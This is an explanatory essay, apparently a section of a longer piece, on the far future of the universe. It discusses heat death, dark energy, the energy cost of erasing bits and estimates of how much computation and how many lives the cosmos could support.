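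They imagined a civilization that uses all the energy it collects to build more collecting machines. To collect an infinite amount of matter in a critical universe, each kilogram of machinery would have to search a volume that grows at least in proportion to time. Short-range forces cannot do this. Gravity attracts matter from great distances, but still not fast enough. If ever-larger structures did form, they would eventually collapse into black holes, along with any life inside them. A machine could collect an infinite amount of radiation only if it started with about 10,000 times the mass of the visible universe.

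In *The Fate of Life in the Universe*, a 1999 article for *Scientific American*, Krauss and Starkman wrote that Frautschi had found that the energy from black holes dwindles faster than the energy needed for scavenging, and that their own results were even worse. They misdescribed Frautschi's result, since he found that there was enough energy for towing but not for repairs.

Krauss and Starkman's general argument also does not quite cover Frautschi's scheme. They considered machines that either wait for matter to fall in or sweep up whatever is in their path, but Frautschi's civilization fetches black holes. The mass it controls grows as t^(1/3), and the volume it searches each year grows as t^(4/3). The volume searched per kilogram therefore grows in proportion to time, just fast enough to meet their requirement. In a critical universe, Frautschi's own objection to his scheme is still stronger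 than theirs.

Krauss and Starkman raised a similar objection to Dyson's hibernation. Sleeping creatures need an alarm clock, but random or quantum events will eventually break any clock made from a finite number of particles, and nobody will be awake to repair it. The creatures would also find it harder to lose heat as the wavelength of their radiation grew larger than their bodies. Krauss and Starkman also made an argument based on finite memory and the energy needed to erase it.

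Dyson replied that life could avoid the quantum limits by growing or by using a different kind of memory. He thought the answer depended on whether life is analog, with continuously varying states, or digital. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) accepts that analog life could rescue Dyson's core argument, but reports that his original scheme fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Analog memory would not remove the horizon or lower the minimum temperature. Krauss and Starkman suggested that wormholes or newly created "baby universes" might provide an escape, though they considered these ideas far more speculative than the rest of their analysis.

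### A maximum entropy that stops rising

Acceleration also changes Frautschi's conclusion that actual entropy falls further and further behind its maximum. Egan recalculated the maximum for the comoving volume that now matches the observable universe. In this calculation, the maximum rises while matter dominates and levels off once dark energy dominates, because each causal region stops taking in new matter.

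Egan preferred to define max S as the entropy at which no free energy is left. A system with energy U and entropy S, next to surroundings at temperature T, has free energy of

F = U - TS,

which reaches zero when S = U/T. The matter in the volume has an energy of about 10^71 joules. Dividing this by the de Sitter temperature gives a maximum of around 10^123 k. Neither quantity changes much in the distant future, so the maximum stays roughly constant. A limit on entropy that the physicist Raphael Bousso proposed in 1999 also levels off near this value.

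Egan estimated that the growth of entropy so far has made less than one part in 10^10 of the energy unusable, so almost all of the free energy remains. But the supply in the volume is now finite, and every process that produces entropy uses some of it. He therefore expected a heat death, either after a finite time or as a limit the universe approaches forever.

His result assumes that the energy of matter in a comoving volume stays constant. Edward Harrison pointed out in 1995 that a civilization could in principle gain energy from the expansion by tethering distant galaxies together. A network of tethers would increase the energy in the volume, and the maximum entropy would start rising again.

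Ćirković, in *Entropy and Eschatology*, reached a similar conclusion about heat death by considering only the space within the event horizon. He accepted that maximum entropy could keep rising forever in a universe containing only matter. With a positive cosmological constant, he defined heat death as the state of maximum entropy within the horizon and considered it inescapable. As matter crosses the horizon, the entropy inside falls but the entropy of the horizon rises. Egan calculated that the horizon's entropy will level off at 2.9 × 10^122 k. This is less than 10^123 k because the event horizon encloses much less space than his comoving volume.

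Pavón and Radicella (2012), in *Does the entropy of the Universe tend to a maximum?*, argued from the history of the expansion that the entropy of the cosmic horizon will level off. Their evidence was weak because 14 of the 15 data points were simulated. They also found that the horizon's entropy could grow without limit if the expansion accelerated for a while and then slowed down forever. They dismissed that case as incompatible with observations, but a future weakening of dark energy could produce a similar pattern.

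### Is dark energy weakening?

The density of a cosmological constant never changes. Cosmologists test whether dark energy behaves this way by measuring w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is exactly -1 for a cosmological constant. If w is greater than -1, dark energy thins out as space expands.

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona maps the positions of galaxies to measure how the universe has expanded. In 2024, its team reported signs that w has changed over time. According to *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026), a larger dataset strengthened the evidence to as much as 4.2 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a result that strong about once in 40,000 tries. The figure depends heavily on which supernova observations researchers combine with the DESI data, and some combinations give much weaker evidence.

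*Study of dynamical dark energy* (September 2026) used a recalibrated set of supernovae and found evidence that dark energy changes over time, but at only about 3 standard deviations. A deviation at least that large would arise by chance about one time in 370, and physicists usually require 5 standard deviations before claiming a discovery. The data favour a w below -1 in the distant past and above -1 more recently, which would mean that dark energy is now weakening. Even if this is correct, measurements of the past do not determine what dark energy will do over the next 10^100 years.

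If dark energy weakens, the consequences for life depend on how far. If it settled at a lower but still positive density, the horizon would be farther away and the minimum temperature lower, but both would remain. If it kept thinning out with w between -1 and -1/3, the expansion would continue to accelerate and most distant matter would stay out of reach, but the horizon would keep receding and the minimum temperature would fall towards zero. Finite energy could then produce infinite entropy, which would revive Dyson's hibernation scheme, although the alarm clocks would still be a problem.

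For Frautschi's scheme to work, the acceleration would have to end, which requires w to rise above -1/3. Krauss and Starkman showed that an unlimited amount of energy could then come within reach of light signals. For gravity to keep building larger structures, dark energy would also have to fade until matter dominated again, and space would have to be almost perfectly flat. A slightly open universe would eventually expand too fast for new structures to form. Even then, tunnelling would disorder solid matter at a fixed rate while the power from black holes declined.

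## From 2001: estimates of computation and value in the far future

A civilization that can reach only a finite supply of free energy can't last forever, but we can still estimate how much it could do before then. Frautschi gave no figure for this, either as computation or as value, but his article provides the principle such estimates need. What a civilization can still do depends on how far the entropy of its surroundings is below the maximum, not just on how much energy it has.

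Some later writers acknowledged Frautschi, and others used the same quantities without citing him. Ćirković and Radujkov, in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context* (2001), listed him among the pioneers of cosmological prediction. Ćirković's *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance* (2002) and its longer version, *Forecast for the Next Eon*, include his article in their reference lists but leave him out of the landmark studies of physical eschatology, the study of the far future using known physics. Ćirković's guide to the field doesn't name him among the field's founders either, but it credits him with refuting the idea of heat death and adds that his conclusion fails in universes with event horizons.

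Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, and Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, take opposite sides in a dispute about computation, and neither paper cites Frautschi.

### The cost of erasing a bit

A computer that resets a random bit of memory turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one. The entropy of the memory falls by k ln 2, so the second law requires at least that much entropy to appear elsewhere. If it goes into surroundings at temperature T as heat, the energy cost is at least

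E = kT ln 2.

In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, published a lower limit on the energy needed to erase one bit of information. The limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature, 2.6 × 10^-23 joules at the temperature of today's background radiation and 2.6 × 10^-53 joules at the de Sitter temperature.

Only steps that destroy information require this energy. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 for three of its four possible input pairs, so an output of 0 isn't enough to recover the inputs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can run reversibly. The computer saves every intermediate result, copies out the answer and then runs backwards until its memory returns to its original state.

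Some erasure is still necessary. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a computer needs blank memory for new records, and that heat and quantum tunnelling cause errors. An error-correcting code can repair a damaged bit by moving the error into spare memory, but the spare memory eventually fills up and needs clearing. Bennett and colleagues add that driving a reversible computer forward creates entropy through a kind of friction, and that faster steps create more. Slower steps reduce the friction but leave more time for errors, so an intermediate speed is best. A civilization could therefore perform far more operations than erasures.

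### What one solar mass could pay for

Ćirković and Radujkov set reversible computing aside and assumed that every step uses kT ln 2 of energy. One solar mass has an energy of 1.8 × 10^47 joules. Dividing this by the energy needed per bit at 2.73 kelvin gives about 7 × 10^69 bits.

They multiplied this figure by an efficiency q, the share of the mass that a civilization can turn into usable energy, and thought that q might exceed 0.5 under optimistic assumptions. Capturing starlight would yield far less. Sandberg and colleagues estimated that a star radiates only about 0.07 per cent of its mass during its life, enough for about 5 × 10^66 bits per solar mass.

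Ćirković and Radujkov used today's background temperature because a civilization that matured soon would have to use energy to cool its computers below it. At the de Sitter temperature, the same solar mass would supply enough energy for 7 × 10^99 bits. They only sketched this case, since other sources of radiation, such as decaying protons and black holes, could keep space warmer than that minimum for a very long time.

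### Does it pay to wait?

The ratio between those two temperatures is about 10^30. Sandberg and colleagues argued that a civilization wanting to compute as much as possible should therefore gather resources early and then sleep until the universe is colder. They called this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer, and offered it as a possible reason nobody has seen aliens. They estimated that the background radiation will cool to the de Sitter temperature in about 1.4 × 10^12 years. The Earth's mass could then power more computation than the whole observable universe could today.

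By their own calculations, the full factor of 10^30 is very hard to obtain because a working civilization warms itself. One that filled a sphere 50 million parsecs (about 160 million light years) in radius and used a single watt in total would have a temperature of 2.8 × 10^-11 kelvin, about 10^19 times the minimum. Using energy more slowly helps only a little, because reducing the power to a ten-thousandth allows only ten times as many erasures with the same energy.

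Below about 10^-8 kelvin, tunnelling replaces heat as the main cause of errors, so further cooling no longer makes memory much more reliable. Sandberg and colleagues considered 10^-8 kelvin a more realistic working temperature. The ordinary matter of a supercluster could then power about 10^93 erasures over 6 × 10^44 years, about 3 × 10^8 times as many as at today's background temperature.

Near 10^-30 kelvin, the same matter would supply enough energy for 10^115 erasures, but the heat from each would take about 10^17 years to radiate away. Doing them one after another would take 10^132 years. Tunnelling would disorder the computer long before then, which is also why Frautschi's scheme failed.

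Bennett and colleagues rejected the assumption that waste entropy has to go into the background radiation. Any system can absorb it if the system's entropy is below the maximum for its energy. The number of bits a civilization can erase this way is

N = (max S − S)/(k ln 2).

Suppose it has a kilogram of water at 350 kelvin and another at 290 kelvin. An engine running between them can power a device that erases bits and puts the waste entropy into the cooler water. The process ends when both are at 320 kelvin. The water's total entropy has then risen by 37 joules per kelvin, enough to erase about 4 × 10^24 bits regardless of the temperature of the sky.

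Frautschi studied this same kind of gap between maximum and actual entropy. Bennett and colleagues, however, defined the maximum as the highest entropy a system can reach given its energy, volume and composition, without using Frautschi's hypothetical black holes.

Robin Hanson, an economist, had made the same point on an email list two decades earlier. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, had suggested cooling computers with black holes because erasing a bit takes less energy at low temperatures. Hanson (1997), in *Re: the ultimate refrigerator*, replied that erasing a bit adds one bit of entropy to the surroundings at any temperature. In a later message, Hanson argued that if erasing bits in the cold gave a net gain, one could erase them there, let them become random again somewhere warm and get free energy from nothing. Any energy from such a cycle comes from the temperature difference, which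 an ordinary heat engine could use equally well. Dai (1998) agreed.

Bennett and colleagues did not show that a civilization could have the whole factor of 10^30 today. They showed that using up the present gap costs nothing later, provided the waste entropy goes into matter that the civilization controls. Waiting pays only once it controls all the matter it can reach and has brought that matter to a single temperature. The remaining source of free energy is then the difference between the matter and the colder background. For matter at temperature T_R with a constant heat capacity C, and a background at temperature T, the number of erasures is

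N = (C/k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)).

The second bracket equals 94 if the matter is at 300 kelvin and the background is at 3 kelvin, and 992 if the civilization waits until the background has cooled to 0.3 kelvin. A civilization that keeps its engine running while the background cools gets only the first 94. Each small drop in temperature yields work proportional to the square of the drop, so the total work from the cooling approaches zero as the steps get smaller.

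Even then, the civilization could put off waiting by trapping background radiation in insulated containers and using it as another store for entropy. It would have to wait only when it ran out of matter to build more containers.

Bennett and colleagues make the stronger case on whether to stay idle now. Sandberg and colleagues' factor still describes how much more computation the last stage of cooling could allow, if a computer could survive long enough to use it. Both calculations simplify the real universe, where the background radiation will become so sparse that exchanging heat with it will take an extremely long time.

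### Black holes as stores for waste entropy

Large black holes are already far colder than the background radiation, so in principle they can absorb much more entropy per joule. A hole's entropy is about 10^77 k times the square of its mass in solar masses. Adding one solar mass of waste heat to a hole of 10^11 solar masses therefore raises its entropy by about 2 × 10^11 × 10^77 k, or 2 × 10^88 k. The same heat would add 5 × 10^69 k to the background radiation, about 4 × 10^18 times less.

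| Where the waste heat goes | Temperature | Most bits erased per solar mass of energy |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings at room temperature | 300 K | 6 × 10^67 |
| Today's background radiation | 2.7 K | 7 × 10^69 |
| Black hole of 10^11 solar masses | 6 × 10^-19 K | 3 × 10^88 |
| Background at the de Sitter temperature | 2.7 × 10^-30 K | 7 × 10^99 |

The figure of 2 × 10^88 k is an upper limit because it is the entropy the hole gains, which can far exceed the waste entropy that goes in. Dropping the Sun into the hole would raise the hole's entropy by the full 2 × 10^88 k but dispose of only the Sun's 10^58 k. To approach the limit, a civilization would have to send in the heat as radiation barely warmer than the hole. Its wavelengths would be comparable to the hole's radius, which is about 65 times the distance from the Sun to Neptune.

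Such cold radiation carries very little power. Sandberg (1997) noted in the same email discussion that a hole's finite area limits how fast it can take in entropy, and Hanson considered this slow flow the main problem with the idea. A hole of 10^11 solar masses absorbs only around 10^-50 watts from radiation near its own temperature, so it would need about 10^90 years to take in one solar mass of energy. Warmer radiation would deliver the energy faster but carry less entropy per joule. Even at 2.7 kelvin, when the hole offers no advantage over the sky, absorbing that much energy would take more than 10^14 years.

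The background radiation will become colder than the hole long before then. Sandberg and colleagues calculated that a hole of 10^9 solar masses will become warmer than the background in 520 billion years. By the same cooling law, a hole of 10^11 solar masses will do so in about 580 billion years. Frautschi expected galaxies to take around 10^20 years to form holes this large, so a civilization would probably have to build one. It would also have to shield the hole from the background radiation and from infalling gas. The gain of 10^18 is therefore available only for tiny amounts of heat.

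The energy put into the hole would eventually come out as Hawking radiation, which a civilization could use against a colder background. But a hole of 10^11 solar masses emits only about one quantum per century. A smaller hole would return the energy sooner but would absorb less entropy.

### From computation to numbers of lives

Ćirković used the entropy of starlight to estimate what humanity loses by delaying the colonization of space. He assumed that people will eventually use all the energy in the Local Supercluster, and that its stars together emit 10^12 times the power of the Sun. A tenth of the starlight emitted in a century would provide enough energy for 5 × 10^69 bits at today's background temperature. He divided this by Dyson's figure of 10^23 bits for a human being and concluded that humanity loses 5 × 10^46 potential lives for each century of delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom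 quoted the result, rounded down to 10^46, in a 2003 article on "astronomical waste", the loss of potential value while the universe's resources go unused.

Ćirković mistakenly treated Dyson's 10^23 bits as the amount for a whole life. The figure covers a single moment of consciousness, about a second. A life of 100 years has about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so the corrected loss is about 2 × 10^37 lives per century. Bostrom's estimate, based on the computing power a star could support and the needs of a human brain, was 10^38.

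These losses are tiny compared with the total supply. A century of starlight is less than one part in 10^14 of the energy in the supercluster's ordinary matter. Bostrom argued that someone who wants to maximize total value should therefore care much more about preventing extinction than about speed. By his estimate, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

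In a 2014 book on superintelligence, Bostrom estimated the total computation available to a civilization that spreads from Earth, using what he called our cosmic endowment. His calculation has four steps:

- Probes travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light could reach about 10^20 stars before the expansion of space puts the rest out of reach.
- Solar collectors around a star like the Sun could capture about 10^26 watts.
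- Computers close to the erasure limit at ordinary temperatures could use this power for about 10^47 operations a second.
- A typical star shines for about 10^18 seconds.

Multiplying the number of stars, the operations per second and the lifetime gives 10^85 operations. Bostrom assumed that simulating a human brain takes 10^18 operations a second, or about 10^27 for a life of 100 years. The 10^85 operations would then be enough to simulate 10^58 lives.

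He presented this as a lower bound, and Ćirković and Radujkov's figure shows how much the physical assumptions matter. Turning 10^20 solar masses entirely into energy would supply enough for 7 × 10^89 bits of computation at 2.73 kelvin, tens of thousands of times his estimate. His assumption that computers run at room temperature accounts for a factor of about 100, and his reliance on starlight accounts for most of the rest.

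The number of lives also depends on how much computation a mind needs. At Dyson's 10^23 bits a second, 10^85 operations would support only about 3 × 10^52 lives. But Dyson derived his figure from the heat a whole human body produces, so it is weak evidence of the minimum computation a mind needs. Reversible computing could also greatly reduce the energy needed per mind.

### Does value grow with computation?

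These figures measure value only if value grows with computation. The case for this is strongest if consciousness depends on how a mind works and not on what it is made of, as Dyson assumed. Running more minds would then create more experience. If each good life also adds the same amount of value however many others there are, value grows in proportion to the number of such lives. According to the LessWrong article *astronomical waste*, Bostrom thought that astronomical waste outweighs all other considerations in moral theories that add up value linearly.

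Sandberg and colleagues relied on a weaker premise, that a civilization has to process information whatever its goals. It needs resources to run happy minds if it values happiness, or to produce and store knowledge if it values knowledge. Even a civilization that values actions for their own sake has to change something in the world, which involves processing information. They therefore used computation as a measure of how much value a civilization could create.

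But some goals stop benefiting from more resources. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledged that a civilization with limited goals might satisfy them with nearby resources. One that values knowledge shared by all its members would gain little from distant galaxies, because accelerating expansion will eventually cut off contact with them. Someone who cares about average well-being would see no benefit in adding more lives of the same quality.

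The link between computation and experience is also uncertain. Ćirković assumed that civilizations try to have as many moments of conscious experience as possible, but called this "highly uncertain" because so little is known about the physical basis of minds. If computation alone doesn't produce consciousness, 10^85 operations might support no lives. Sandberg and colleagues also considered whether energy could create value without computation, in which case waiting for a colder universe might bring no benefit. They asked whether physics limits how much value a kilogram of matter can hold, as it limits how much information it can hold, but had no answer.

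Computation can also support suffering, so the same resources could make the future very bad. Estimates of how many minds could exist, such as Bostrom's figure of 10^58 lives, show how much is at stake only if one also considers how good or bad those lives would be.

Someone who accepts that value adds up linearly might still give these resources less weight. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), Wei Dai considered the possibility that other universes have far more resources than ours. Before knowing which universe they were in, people who want to maximize total value would have agreed to trade influence in a small universe for more influence in a large one. Dai suggested that they might therefore act as if they had made that deal, though he recognized that many would not accept the argument.
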